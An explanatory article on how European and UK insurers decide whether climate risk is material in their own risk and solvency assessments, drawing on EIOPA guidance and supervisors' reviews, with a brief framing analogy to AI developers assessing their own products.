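# Insurers that declare climate risk immaterial in their own risk assessments, and what this shows about self-assessment by AI developers

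## What is an insurer's own risk assessment, and what happens when it calls a risk immaterial?

Insurers in the European Union and the United Kingdom must regularly assess their own risks and report the result to their supervisor, in what is called the own risk and solvency assessment, or ORSA. The ORSA covers every risk that could matter to the insurer's finances, and since 2021 EU supervisors have had explicit guidance to look for climate change in it. An insurer that concludes climate change is not a material risk to its business, and explains why, is exempt under the guidance from the long-range climate analysis expected of other insurers. The insurer makes this judgement itself, before doing most of the analysis that could prove it wrong. Companies that train the most capable AI models also judge the dangers of their own products, so the insurers' experience has some relevance to AI.

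The ORSA is part of Solvency II, the EU's rulebook for insurers' capital, governance and reporting. A national supervisor (EU documents call it a national competent authority) oversees the insurers based in each EU country, and EIOPA, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, coordinates these supervisors. The UK has its own version of Solvency II. Its supervisor is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees banks and insurers. The PRA has its own two-step process for climate risk.

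### Why the capital requirement is not enough

Solvency II requires every insurer to hold a minimum amount of capital, called the solvency capital requirement (SCR). The SCR is the amount an insurer needs to survive a one-in-200 loss, meaning one with a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in the next year. Insurers calculate it with a standard formula, or with their own model if the supervisor approves it.

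The SCR covers only quantifiable risks over one year, and its assumptions may not fit a particular company. In its *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015), which contains its guidelines on the ORSA, EIOPA told insurers that they cannot simply rely on the regulatory requirement to be adequate for their business. In the ORSA, the insurer must therefore estimate the capital and other protection it needs for all its material risks, including those it cannot quantify. It also checks that it will keep meeting the regulatory requirements and assesses whether its own risks differ from the assumptions behind the SCR.

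*Directive (EU) 2025/2 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which revises Solvency II, gives two reasons for dealing with climate risks in the ORSA: they are hard to quantify, or they build up over a longer period than the one year used to calculate the SCR.

The ORSA does not itself set a capital requirement, so an insurer that finds climate risk material does not automatically have to hold more capital. It does take on further analysis, which an insurer that finds the risk immaterial avoids.

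### Who writes the assessment and who reads it

The insurer carries out its own ORSA at least once a year and chooses its own methods, which may range from simple stress tests to complex economic models. Under the 2015 guidelines, the board has to steer the exercise, challenge the results and approve them before the conclusions go to the relevant staff. The insurer keeps a record detailed enough for a qualified third party to evaluate, and sends a report to its supervisor. It must project its capital needs over at least the period of its business plan, commonly three to five years, though EIOPA asks insurers to take longer-term risks into account where appropriate.

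Insurers do not publish the report, so policyholders, investors and researchers cannot read an insurer's reasons for dismissing a risk. Most of what outsiders know about those reasons comes from supervisors' summaries of the reports.

In 2026 EIOPA consulted on deleting around 83 of 294 Solvency II guidelines, including some on the ORSA, because it considered them redundant or already part of normal practice. According to *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), one of the Actuarial Association of Europe's objections was that practice may be consistent because of a guideline, so deleting the guideline could undo that consistency.

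### What counts as climate risk, and what counts as material

Supervisors divide climate risk into two kinds. Physical risk is loss from weather events and gradual changes in the climate. More frequent severe hailstorms, for instance, push up claims on motor policies. Transition risk is loss from changes in policy, technology and markets as the economy cuts its emissions. A marine insurer, for example, would have fewer tankers to insure if the world shipped less oil and gas.

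Insurers don't list either kind of climate risk separately in their accounts. EIOPA's *Opinion on the supervision of the use of climate change risk scenarios* (2021) maps both onto the risk categories insurers already use, such as underwriting risk (claims exceed what the insurer priced for), market risk (investments lose value) and credit risk (a borrower or reinsurer fails to pay). A life insurer that covers no buildings can still be exposed to climate risk through bonds issued by a town on a flood plain.

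The Opinion also restates the Solvency II definition of materiality. A risk is material if ignoring it could influence the decisions or judgement of the people who use the information. For the ORSA, EIOPA says those people are the insurer's board and its relevant staff.

The definition includes no share of premiums, assets or capital above which a risk must be treated as material. EU law does use such thresholds elsewhere. For example, the revised Solvency II rules on the ORSA let an insurer skip a test concerning the interest rates it uses to value its obligations, for any currency that accounts for no more than 5% of its future insurance cash flows. Climate risk has no equivalent threshold, so two insurers with similar portfolios could apply the definition in good faith and disagree about whether the risk is material.

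The test is also somewhat circular, because the people whose judgement decides what is material work for the company that applies it. A board with no interest in climate change might take the same decisions whether or not the ORSA mentioned it, and could then call the risk immaterial. It is then up to the supervisor to argue that the word "could" in the test makes information material if it is capable of changing a decision, whatever this particular board thinks.

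### The Opinion's steps

EIOPA issued the Opinion in April 2021, after a survey in which no more than 13% of ORSAs referred to climate scenarios. The Opinion's paragraphs on materiality and scenarios set out a sequence.

The insurer first identifies its material climate risks (paragraphs 3.8 to 3.13). EIOPA wants this materiality screen to combine qualitative and quantitative analysis. For the qualitative analysis, the insurer works out which climate drivers matter for which of its ordinary risk categories. The Opinion's annexes include tables of examples, one for life and health insurers and one for other insurers. For the quantitative analysis, the insurer can measure the carbon footprint of its investments and map the locations of the property it insures.

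In paragraph 3.13 of its Opinion, EIOPA warns that insurers should consider how climate change will alter physical risks, because a place that does not flood today may flood once the sea has risen. It also warns them not to "prematurely conclude" that physical risk is immaterial just because reinsurance, the cover insurers buy for themselves, currently pays for the losses. Elsewhere in the Opinion, EIOPA notes that growing physical risk may limit the reinsurance available.

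An insurer that concludes that climate change is not a material risk has to explain in its ORSA report to the supervisor how it reached that conclusion (paragraph 3.14). The Opinion is stricter than an earlier EIOPA report on ORSA guidelines, under which insurers judged materiality themselves and had to justify calling a risk immaterial only if the supervisor asked. However, paragraph 3.14 sets no minimum content or standard of evidence for the explanation.

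An insurer with material exposures then carries out climate scenario analysis, which means estimating how it would fare under assumed paths of warming and climate policy. Paragraph 3.18 calls for at least two long-term scenarios, where appropriate: one in which global warming stays below 2°C, preferably at no more than 1.5°C, and one in which it exceeds 2°C. EIOPA suggests looking decades ahead. For climate purposes, it defines the short term as the next five to ten years, the middle term as the period to mid-century and the long term as the period to the end of the century. Even the short term is at least as long as a typical planning horizon.

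An example in the Opinion's annex gives an idea of what such an analysis can turn up. An imaginary insurer covers flood damage in Finland and Sweden and loses an average of 5 units a year in each. Researchers at the European Commission had estimated how river-flood damage across each economy would grow with warming. The insurer assumes that its own losses will grow in the same proportion:

*future average loss = present average loss × (projected flood damage ÷ present flood damage)*

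At 3°C of warming, Sweden's expected damage rises from €228 million to €1,544 million a year, so the average loss rises from 5 to about 33.9 (5 × 1,544 ÷ 228).

| Average yearly flood loss, today's economy | Now | 1.5°C | 2°C | 3°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 5 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 13.1 |
| Sweden | 5 | 9.2 | 17.1 | 33.9 |

The method is a rough approximation, as EIOPA says, but it shows that two portfolios with identical present losses are very different. An insurer that screened only on present losses would miss this.

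EIOPA allows long-term scenarios to be less precise than the rest of the ORSA. Insurers can update them less than once a year if they have no new material exposures, and beginners can start with largely qualitative work.

Paragraph 3.20 exempts an insurer from the expectation to run two long-term scenarios if it has "concluded, and explained" that climate risk is not material. The insurer must give its reasons, and the supervisor can object to them, but the insurer does not need approval before using the exemption. By contrast, under the revised Solvency II rules, an insurer that does not qualify as small and non-complex needs its supervisor's prior approval to use the simplifications meant for those that do.

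### What each answer triggers

Put in order, the Opinion's questions look like this:

1. **Is any exposure to climate risk material?** If no, the insurer explains its conclusion in the ORSA report and stops. If yes, it lists the material exposures and goes on.
2. **What could those exposures cost in the short term?** The insurer puts them through stress tests or scenario analyses where appropriate, as it would other material risks.
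3. **How would the business hold up over decades?** The insurer runs at least two long-term scenarios, one on each side of 2°C.
4. **What follows for the business?** The insurer reports its methods, main assumptions, results and conclusions to the supervisor, and uses the analysis in its strategic planning.

An insurer can stop only at the first question, and answering "no" there takes much less work than answering "yes". An insurer that answers "no" must explain why, in addition to any analysis it did to screen the risk. If it answers "yes", it may need extra staff, outside data and complex models. EIOPA acknowledged the costs of these but did not estimate them. It added that such costs are generally a heavier burden for small insurers, though a small insurer with business in only one or two markets may also have a simpler analysis to do.

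An insurer that wrongly finds climate risk immaterial is also less likely to discover its mistake than one that wrongly finds it material, because it never runs the scenarios that would have shown the error. The other insurer runs them, sees small losses, and has wasted some effort. The demand in paragraph 3.13 to look ahead during the screen itself reduces this problem, as does repeating the ORSA every year, but an insurer can still give the same answer on the same grounds each year until its supervisor objects.

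### The force of the Opinion, and the law that follows it

EIOPA addressed the Opinion to national supervisors, under a power to build a common supervisory culture, so its paragraphs describe what supervisors "should expect" of insurers. Insurers' binding duty comes from the Solvency II Directive, which already required them to assess the risks they face in the short and long term. EIOPA described the Opinion as only confirming and clarifying that law, and repeated in its *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change* (2025) that it had not set out to introduce new rules. A supervisor who wants to challenge a weak explanation therefore has to rely on the Directive's general duties and use the Opinion as a guide to what those duties mean.

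From 30 January 2027, a new Article 45a in the revised Solvency II will make the screen and the scenarios legal requirements. Every insurer must assess whether it has a material exposure to climate risk. Those with material exposure must specify at least two long-term scenarios, one with warming below 2°C and one with warming significantly above it, and analyse their effects at least every three years. Small and non-complex insurers must still carry out the screen but are exempt from the scenarios, even if their exposure is material. The article sets no numerical threshold for materiality either. It requires an insurer to "demonstrate the materiality of its exposure" but has no separate sentence on explaining a finding of immateriality, so supervisors will probably still need paragraph 3.14 of the Opinion.

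The new law will also require insurers to state in their published solvency report whether they have a material exposure to climate risk and, where relevant, whether they have taken any action. If they report no material exposure, the law does not require them to publish their reasoning, which can stay in the ORSA report.

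## What did EIOPA find when it read insurers' assessments across Europe?

EIOPA examined how insurers across Europe treat climate risk in their ORSAs, first in the assessments for 2019 and again in 2024. Insurers used climate scenarios far more by the second exercise. EIOPA did not publish how many insurers called the risk immaterial in either exercise. In 2024, it found that countries with comparable exposures reported different conclusions about materiality, and it could not fully explain why.

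### The ORSAs for 2019

For the first exercise, EIOPA sent an information request to the national supervisors, and those in all 30 countries of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) replied. They had analysed the ORSAs of 1,682 insurers, about three quarters of those under Solvency II. These insurers held over 80% of the market, measured by premiums for non-life insurance and by assets for life insurance.

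EIOPA reported in an annex to its 2021 Opinion that no more than 13% of the ORSAs, or about 218, referred to climate scenarios. The true figure was probably lower, because many countries' totals included ORSAs that assessed or mentioned climate risk without running a scenario. Some insurers did their climate analysis outside the ORSA. One of Europe's largest insurance groups, for example, used scenarios that ran to 2040 and included warming of up to 4°C. But when supervisors in 23 countries checked other documents from 820 insurers, such as annual and sustainability reports, they found references to climate scenarios in no more than 10% of them.

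Of the climate analyses that supervisors found described in ORSAs, 58% were qualitative, 20% were quantitative and 22% were both. EIOPA does not say how many ORSAs these percentages are based on. If they are based on the same ORSAs as the 13%, then at most about 5.5% of all the ORSAs (42% of 13%) included any quantitative analysis of climate risk.

The qualitative analyses often described the risks, their possible effects and the insurer's protections, such as reinsurance. Some insurers scored the probability and impact of each risk as low, medium or high. Supervisors recorded no explicit assessment by insurers of their exposure to transition risk, yet insurers wrote quite extensively about how they were reducing it, often by refusing to invest in coal.

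Most of the quantitative analyses estimated how worse weather would affect non-life claims, usually over one to five years or over a period the insurer didn't specify. One insurer raised its loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) by 5% a year in the lines of business that climate change affects. EIOPA found these analyses hard to distinguish from ordinary natural catastrophe tests. One of its examples is a set of events that includes a UK earthquake and a European earthquake, which have little to do with climate.

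A few insurers went further. One used a high-emissions pathway from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and raised its estimates of flood losses by 38% and of losses from the sea submerging land by 82%. Another estimated how its investments would fare up to 2033 if the world were heading for 1.5°C, 2°C or 3°C of warming.

### The reasons insurers gave

EIOPA writes that insurers "sometimes" explained that climate risk was not material to them because of their business model or the reinsurance they had in place. It does not say how many insurers did this, or how many gave each reason.

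EIOPA lists separately the reasons insurers gave for not doing further quantitative scenario analysis:

- They were uncertain about the future effects of climate change, and lacked knowledge and data about them.
- Climate change involves so many risk drivers that they found its impact on their own business difficult to quantify.
- The effects are long-term, while an ORSA commonly looks three to five years ahead.

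The difference matters when counting immateriality findings. An insurer that expects its reinsurers to pay for storm damage is making a claim about the size of its own losses, which a supervisor can check. An insurer that lacks data has made no such claim, and its losses could be large. The short horizon is easier to confuse with immateriality, because an insurer might reason that a risk is not material if it has little effect over the period its business plan covers. However, EIOPA's summary lists the short horizon only as a reason for not quantifying the risk.

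Many of the other 87% of insurers recognised climate risk in their ORSAs, often in a section on emerging risks, but described it in generic terms and did not assess what it could do to their own business. This seems to have been a more common failing than dismissing the risk. These insurers were also writing before the Opinion, so some may never have formally asked themselves whether the risk was material.

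### The 2024 exercise

In the Opinion, EIOPA said that two years after publication it would start to monitor how supervisors applied the guidance. In 2022 it issued further guidance on how to carry out the analysis, partly to reduce the cost for small and mid-sized insurers. It ran the monitoring exercise in 2024 and published the main findings in July 2025. EIOPA's *Public Statement on the monitoring exercise* (2025) is four pages long and contains no results for individual countries.

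Most insurers in the sample now included climate scenarios in their ORSAs and considered both physical and transition risk. Many used quantitative methods, and a growing number linked their findings to specific management actions. Many took their scenarios from international bodies such as the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors. But many still struggled to look beyond the usual ORSA horizon, partly because they lacked data, a complaint insurers had already made in 2019.

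EIOPA was not entirely consistent about what "most" insurers were doing. In a news release on the same day, EIOPA (2025) said that most included climate "risk assessments". This is a weaker claim, because an insurer that screens for climate risk, finds it immaterial and stops there has included an assessment but no scenario. *Managing climate risk while balancing calls for regulatory simplification* (2025), an article EIOPA wrote for a finance magazine that September, repeated the stronger claim, which is probably what EIOPA meant. EIOPA has not given a percentage for either claim.

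The two exercises also covered very different groups of insurers:

| | ORSAs for 2019 | 2024 exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Share of insurers covered | about 75% | about 26% |
| Share of the market covered | over 80% | about 85% |
| Insurers using climate scenarios in the ORSA | at most 13% | "most" |
| Insurers calling climate risk immaterial | "sometimes" | no figure |

A few large companies sell most of Europe's insurance, so a sample can cover 85% of the market with only about a quarter of the insurers. The average insurer in the 2024 sample was about 16 times as large as the average insurer outside it:

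*(85 ÷ 26) ÷ (15 ÷ 74) ≈ 16*

The sample therefore gives a good picture of the companies that hold most of the business, but a poor one of the typical insurer. EIOPA acknowledges that more work may be needed, particularly on smaller insurers.

The number of insurers using scenarios has very likely grown since 2019, so the apparent progress is probably not just the result of leaving out small companies. If 1,682 insurers were three quarters of the total, there were about 2,240 altogether. If that number has not changed much, the 2024 sample contained about 580 insurers, and "most" of them means more than 290. In 2019, supervisors found no more than about 218 ORSAs that referred to scenarios, in a sample nearly three times as large.

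The share of all insurers that use scenarios is less certain. Just over half of the 26% sampled is about 13% of all insurers, so the overall share could be about that low if almost no insurer outside the sample used scenarios. That is unlikely, but EIOPA has published nothing that rules it out.

It is also unclear whether the missing insurers would be more or less likely to call climate risk immaterial. A small company may have hardly any exposure, or it may insure hundreds of houses in the same river valley. Small insurers do have a stronger incentive to stop at the materiality screen, because scenario analysis costs them more relative to their size.

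### Similar exposures, different conclusions

The results of insurers' materiality assessments varied widely between countries in the 2024 exercise. EIOPA doubts that insurers' risk profiles differ enough to explain all the variation. It found several cases in which countries had similar exposures but different outcomes. EIOPA suggests that insurers may be applying different thresholds, methods or "levels of ambition", and that limited data most probably contributes. It wants national supervisors to follow this up.

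This is the most useful evidence from either exercise on whether insurers can be relied on to screen themselves. If an insurer's conclusion depended only on its exposure, similar groups of insurers should reach similar conclusions in every country. If they don't, the conclusion also depends on how the insurer does the assessment or on what its supervisor accepts. EIOPA does not blame supervisors for the variation, but it reports that their climate work is more mature in some countries than in others.

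The comparison has weaknesses, however. EIOPA does not name the countries, explain how it measured their exposures or say how far apart the results were. Two countries can have similar exposures while their insurers do not, for example if a national compensation scheme absorbs much of the flood damage in only one of them. One insurer's ORSA for 2019 allowed for such a scheme. In a small country, the sample might also include only a handful of insurers, so one or two decisions could change the national result. EIOPA says it needs to do more work to understand the causes.

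Even a perfect comparison between countries would not show which insurers were wrong. Suppose 60% of insurers in one country and 20% in another called climate risk immaterial, though their exposures were the same. Insurers in the first country might be dismissing a serious risk, or those in the second might be too cautious. Both groups might also be within the rules, since Solvency II has no numerical threshold. If the percentages had matched, insurers in both countries could still have made the same mistake.

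The comparison is even weaker evidence about insurers' motives. An insurer that wants to avoid extra work could submit much the same explanation as one that has poor flood data. By referring to "levels of ambition", EIOPA hints that some insurers are not trying very hard, but it offers this only as a possibility.

Supervisors could narrow down the causes if they knew what threshold each insurer was using. EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on the proposal for Regulatory Technical Standards* (2024), a set of draft rules on managing sustainability risks, would have required insurers to explain their thresholds. EIOPA wanted each insurer to set and document its own clear, quantifiable threshold, and to explain the assumptions behind classifying a risk as non-material. It did not propose a common threshold, because it thought the right level depended on the insurer.

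Two insurers might both expect climate change to cost them 3% of their capital, but one treats losses above 2% as material and the other sets the threshold at 5%. They would reach different conclusions only because they disagree about how much loss matters, and a supervisor could see this at once if both stated their thresholds. If they used the same threshold and still reached different conclusions, the supervisor would know to look at their data and methods.

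EIOPA planned to take the results of the monitoring exercise into account in these standards. The European Commission has since given the standards lower priority. In reply to a question submitted in August 2026, EIOPA (2026) confirmed that it had not published a final report on them.

### The missing percentage

EIOPA compared the outcomes between countries, so it must have collected some information on how many insurers found climate risk immaterial. It has not published the share in its statement, news release or magazine article.

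Subtracting the insurers that use scenarios from the total doesn't show how many found climate risk immaterial. Some insurers without scenarios will have found the risk immaterial and used the exemption, but others may have found it material and failed to do the analysis. An insurer can also run a scenario, see small losses and conclude that the risk is immaterial.

Later publications do not fill the gap. The "materiality" outlook in EIOPA's *April 2026 Insurance Risk Dashboard* (2026) reflects how 23 national supervisors expect each risk to change over the next 12 months, and does not count insurers' own conclusions. In January, the actuarial consultancy Milliman (2026) introduced its own survey of European life insurers by noting that there was only limited pan-European information on how they approach climate risk in their ORSAs.

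Better data may come from the supervisors' current work, though EIOPA has not committed to publishing a count. EIOPA's *Union-wide strategic supervisory priorities* (2025) made sustainability risks one of two main focus areas for 2026. According to *EIOPA 2026 Priorities* (2025), by the law firm William Fry, this includes checking how deep insurers' materiality assessments go and how credible the climate scenarios in their ORSAs are.

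The revised Solvency II will require insurers to state in their public solvency reports whether they have a material exposure to climate risk, and outsiders will then be able to count the answers for themselves. Until then, any figures have to come from supervisors' reviews of their own national markets.

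## What have the UK regulator and national supervisors found?

Supervisors in the UK, Luxembourg, Ireland, Germany and the Netherlands have all reviewed how the companies they oversee assess climate risk. Those in the UK, Ireland and the Netherlands wanted better explanations of the assumptions behind companies' results. In Luxembourg, about two thirds of companies did not mention climate risk in their ORSAs at all. None of the reviews described here gives the share of insurers that called the risk immaterial, which is also missing from EIOPA's work.

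### The PRA's letter of October 2022

The PRA first issued expectations on climate risk in April 2019. They apply to both banks and insurers, and the PRA usually reports on the two together as "firms". A finding about most firms could therefore be true of most banks but only a few insurers.

In the letter *Thematic feedback on the PRA's supervision of climate-related financial risk*, Woods (2022), the PRA's chief executive, told firms how well they were meeting the expectations. He drew on the PRA's supervision of firms of all sizes and on a 2021 exercise that explored how banks and insurers would fare under different climate scenarios. He reported that firms had taken "concrete and positive steps" but that all needed to make further progress.

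The finding most relevant to the ORSA is that, in most cases, firms did not give enough context for a reader to fully understand how they had decided that they held enough capital against climate risk. They often gave minimal information about their models, assumptions, judgements and proxies (stand-ins for missing data), and how uncertain the results were.

A reassuring result is hard to check when the insurer does not state its assumptions. If an insurer reports that climate change would cost it 1% of its capital but does not say how much warming it assumed or which claims it included, a supervisor cannot tell whether the insurer's exposure is small or its assumptions were mild.

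The most effective firms had worked methodically through how climate change could affect their capital, and could explain why they were or were not holding capital specifically for climate risk. Woods did not criticise firms simply for holding none.

Woods mentions immateriality only once, in a passage on the solvency reports that insurers publish and the banks' equivalent. He writes that many firms that disclosed no material climate risks gave no information on why they considered the risks immaterial. He gives no count and does not separate insurers from banks. An insurer might have given its reasons privately in its ORSA, or publicly in its annual report or a separate climate report, where firms generally put their main climate disclosures. The passage is therefore good evidence that the solvency reports often omitted the reasons, but much weaker evidence that firms had none.

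Only two observations in the letter's annex concern insurers alone. There are more about banks:

| | Insurers | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses | Managers generally needed to give more thought to climate risk in underwriting and build it into existing processes | Some had no clear timetable for including climate in credit decisions. In general, banks had an incomplete picture of their counterparties' exposures and used simplified models for several kinds of lending |
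| Good practice | Some could model a wide range of physical vulnerabilities, and could identify and correct for the limits of models they bought from others | Some were setting up processes to collect data from counterparties |

Property insurers take on most of their physical risk through underwriting, so the weakness there matters for the materiality screen. If managers have not thought enough about how climate change affects the policies they sell, they are poorly placed to say the effect is immaterial.

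Some firms still said that gaps in their data made it hard to form a view of their risks. EIOPA had recorded the same complaint in the ORSAs for 2019. Woods said firms should use proxies and suitably conservative assumptions until they have better data. On that approach, a lack of data does not justify treating the risk as small.

### What the PRA added in 2025

In its *Climate Change Adaptation Report 2025*, published in January, the PRA (2025) again concluded that all firms needed to make further progress. Its deadline for firms to put the 2019 expectations into practice as far as possible had passed three years earlier.

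However, the report is not entirely independent evidence, because the PRA refers to its earlier feedback and repeats parts of it almost word for word. One repeated finding is that many firms could not say what their scenario exercises were designed to achieve. The PRA did find that firms' knowledge of scenario analysis and their models had matured since 2019, and that some firms had better approaches as a result. But it found that scenario analysis was generally still not good enough to support strategic decisions. The PRA does not say how many firms found climate risk immaterial.

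The PRA writes that climate risks "will affect every customer, every company, in all sectors of the economy". An effect can be too small to be material, but the PRA also argues that the risks are foreseeable even though their exact mix is uncertain: either emissions continue on their current path and physical risks grow, or the world cuts emissions and faces greater transition risks. An insurer that wants to dismiss climate risk as a whole would have to argue that neither future could do it much harm.

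The PRA gives an example of how past losses can mislead. The Thames Barrier now protects London from tidal surges and river floods. To keep that protection in the long run, London will at some point need pumps alongside the movable barrier, and at another point a permanently closed barrier with pumps. If nobody has adapted the defences by either point, the impact of a flood rises sharply. An insurer of London homes that looked only at its past flood claims would see the benefit of a working barrier but not these thresholds.

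In April 2025 the PRA proposed more detailed expectations in consultation paper CP10/25. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA proposes updates to supervisory expectations on managing climate-related risks* (2025), the PRA said firms had begun to build their capabilities since 2019, but that progress was uneven and they had more to do.

The PRA's own wording may be partly to blame. In its January report, the PRA said it had deliberately kept the 2019 expectations high-level because the subject was new and it wanted firms to have room to innovate. Two insurers acting in good faith could have read those expectations differently, much as EIOPA suspects that insurers in different countries apply different thresholds. Firms later asked for more clarity. The new draft was meant to be clearer and more detailed, according to Milliman's *Consultation Paper 10/25* (Booth, Mahabir and colleagues,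 2025). The PRA issued the final version that December, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA PS25/25 Enhancing banks' and insurers' approaches to managing climate-related risks* (2025).

### Luxembourg's search of 969 ORSAs

Luxembourg's insurance supervisor, the Commissariat aux Assurances (CAA), searched 969 ORSAs covering 2019 to 2022 for keywords about climate risk and reported the results in its *Note d'information n°23/9 relative au suivi de la mise en œuvre* (2023). The 2022 reports came from 233 companies: 29 life insurers, 33 non-life insurers, 10 insurance groups and 161 reinsurers.

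Most of the reinsurers are captives, which are insurance companies that a business group owns to insure its own risks. The CAA gives separate figures for the reinsurers that must report to it every quarter.

| Share of ORSAs that mention climate risk | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life insurers | 19% | 74% | 83% |
| Non-life insurers | 29% | 62% | 76% |
| Insurance groups | 33% | 67% | 70% |
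| Reinsurers that report quarterly | 20% | 38% | 73% |
| All reinsurers | not given | 10% | 14% |

These shares include every insurer that wrote about climate risk, whatever it concluded. An insurer that wrote one sentence calling climate change immaterial would count the same as one that ran several scenarios. Some mentions were brief. In 2021, 15 more life insurers' ORSAs referred to climate risk than in 2020, and 11 of those 15 contained fewer than nine keywords.

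The CAA found signs that quality was improving too. Between 2021 and 2022, the median number of keywords rose from 7 to 14 for life insurers and from 19 to 22 for non-life insurers. A keyword count alone is a poor measure of quality, but the CAA also read reports that mentioned the subject several times. It found better governance and more company-specific analysis, and more insurers had estimated the cost of their scenarios, though only a few had estimated the effect on their solvency.

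In an earlier review of ORSAs from 2019 to 2021, the CAA found that insurers often covered climate change in the sections on governance and risk management. The CAA wanted more company-specific scenarios and more attention to what climate change meant for each company's overall solvency needs, according to *ESG in the insurance sector*, a summary by the law firm Arendt.

The CAA writes that insurers "frequently" judged the risks to be material, including many of the direct insurers, groups and larger reinsurers, but it gives no percentage. It mentions insurers that judged the risk immaterial only in passing, when it says that companies were still developing their analysis, except those that were already well advanced or had found the risk immaterial. This is what one would expect if a finding of immateriality ends the work, though the CAA does not say how many companies had stopped or whether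 they were right to stop.

The figures also make it possible to compare dismissal with silence. If the percentages for 2022 refer to the 233 companies, then the number that mentioned climate risk was about:

*24 life + 25 non-life + 7 groups + 23 reinsurers = 79*

The other 154 or so, about two thirds of the total, did not mention it. By the CAA's account, not all of the 79 called the risk immaterial, so the ratio of silence to dismissal must be higher than 154 to 79, or about two to one. A keyword search can miss unusual wording, but probably not often enough to change this.

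Insurers cannot use the exemption by simply leaving climate risk out of the ORSA. The CAA reminded them that they must consider the risk even when they think it insignificant, and must then explain why. Some of the companies that did not mention climate change may have considered it and found nothing worth reporting, while others may never have considered it. A supervisor reading the ORSA cannot tell which. An explicit finding of immateriality, even a poor one, at least gives the supervisor something to challenge.

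### Ireland's reviews of materiality assessments

The Central Bank of Ireland has looked more directly at how insurers decide whether climate risk is material. It began with the ORSAs of 39 life insurers, non-life insurers and reinsurers, according to Mondaq's *Central Bank updates (re)insurers on key regulatory developments*. Arthur Cox's *CBI Insurance Newsletter for September 2022*, by an Irish law firm, lists the central bank's three main lessons. Insurers should take a broad view of their exposure, including secondary impacts, and consider effects on their business model beyond the short term. They should also link the assessment to their strategy, so that they manage or reduce the risks rather than only monitor them.

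The Central Bank of Ireland also told insurers to start treating climate change as a key risk instead of an emerging one (*Central Bank launches consultation on climate change risk guidance*). In the ORSAs for 2019, EIOPA had found many of the generic descriptions in the section on emerging risks.

After another round of ORSA feedback in 2023, Ireland's central bank saw some improvement but thought insurers could do more, according to *FIG Top 5 at 5* (2023), a weekly digest from the law firm Matheson. By then the bank had also issued guidance that insurers should document their materiality assessments well enough to justify the conclusions, according to William Fry's *Publication of the Central Bank's Final Guidance for Irish (Re)Insurers*.

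The central bank then reviewed the materiality assessments. Matheson's *FIG Top 5 at 5* (2024) reports that the first review covered 29 life insurers, non-life insurers and reinsurers. Most had made efforts to meet the guidance, according to Arthur Cox's *CBI Insurance Newsletter September 2024* (2024), and the central bank accepted that no single approach would suit every company. However, an insurer could make such efforts and still reach the wrong conclusion.

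The central bank carried out a second review in 2025, of a new group of insurers, which shows more clearly what can go wrong. Matheson's *FIG Top 5 at 5* (2025) lists the stronger and weaker practices it found, but not how common each was.

One weakness was in the baseline scenario, the climate path an insurer assumes when it judges its exposure. Some insurers did not explicitly consider one, or gave no reason for their choice. Others used their business plan. This could greatly affect the result, because a plan for the next few years may leave out most of the change the insurer is supposed to be assessing. In the better assessments, insurers explained which path they had chosen, why, and what it could mean for the business.

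Insurers' analysis of indirect, or second-order, effects was also weak. For example, bonds an insurer holds can lose value when a flood hits the companies that issued them. Such effects could make up most of the climate risk for an insurer with few direct exposures, so leaving them out could make a material risk look immaterial.

The central bank's third complaint was that some insurers did not connect their climate analysis to their business model and strategy. At those companies, the climate assessment was unlikely to influence the board's decisions, whatever it contained.

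Matheson's account does not give the number of insurers in the second review that found the risk immaterial. The list of weaknesses also does not show that any insurer reached the wrong conclusion, since a badly argued conclusion can still be correct.

### Germany and the Netherlands

BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, reported in *Fine-tuning climate scenarios* (2023) that only 25% of German insurers were using climate stress tests and scenario analyses at the end of 2021. This is about twice EIOPA's maximum of 13% for the 2019 ORSAs, but the two figures are not directly comparable because BaFin asked how insurers measure the risk, not only what they write in the ORSA.

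Many of the other 75% may have lacked climate scenarios at the end of 2021 because they had not started on them, not because they had found climate risk immaterial. Koch (2022), in *Accounting for climate-change scenarios in the ORSA*, notes that German insurers were due to include these scenarios in their ORSA reports for the first time in 2022.

BaFin also excused insurers with a low risk profile from running long-term climate scenarios, and from giving reasons if they found climate risk immaterial. EIOPA still asks for those reasons in its Opinion. BaFin's exception saves small companies some work, but it also means that BaFin could not use their ORSA reports to check their reasons or find out which were most common.

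More recent German evidence covers the whole financial sector. *Considerable room for improvement* (Auert-Bohlander, Buck and Wienstroer, 2025) reports on a BaFin study of physical climate risks, which found that many companies were addressing these risks but were still far from fully integrating them into their risk management.

The Dutch supervisor, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), asked insurers to assess themselves. *Breakout duurzaamheid en ESG*, a set of DNB slides for insurers, reports that in one round 70% were making action plans on sustainability and 90% had included it in their investment policy. Their underwriting policies were still at an early stage, and they often lacked risk limits and indicators. In the 2024 round, DNB asked when each insurer had last carried out a materiality analysis, and "not carried out" was a possible answer. DNB's *Duurzaamheid in verzekeren* sets a goal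 for 2025 that every insurer should know the material risks it faces from climate change.

DNB then examined the materiality analyses and ORSAs of 13 insurers: four large, seven medium-sized and two small. *ESG-risico's* gives DNB's first impressions, which were mostly positive. The insurers paid a lot of attention to the financial risks from climate change and made many quantitative estimates, for both their investments and their insurance business. DNB thought they could support their scenario assumptions better. It also asked where to draw the line between a general natural catastrophe scenario and a climate scenario, a problem EIOPA had noticed in the ORSAs for 2019.

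These results are more encouraging than those from Ireland, but the sample was small, and 11 of the 13 insurers were large or medium-sized. DNB has not said how many of the 13 found climate risk immaterial.

### Which kinds of insurer call the risk immaterial?

*Aktuelle CSRD-Berichterstattung*, by the consultancy PwC, covers 24 insurers that had published reports under the EU's sustainability reporting rules, 23 of which rated transition risk as material. These reports are separate from the ORSA, and the rules are aimed at large companies and have their own definition of materiality, so the result is weak evidence about smaller insurers or about the ORSA.

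In PwC's breakdown, all 23 insurers had identified at least one material transition risk in their investments, but only 12 of the 24 had identified one in their insurance business. Half would therefore have found no material transition risk if they had screened only the policies they sell.

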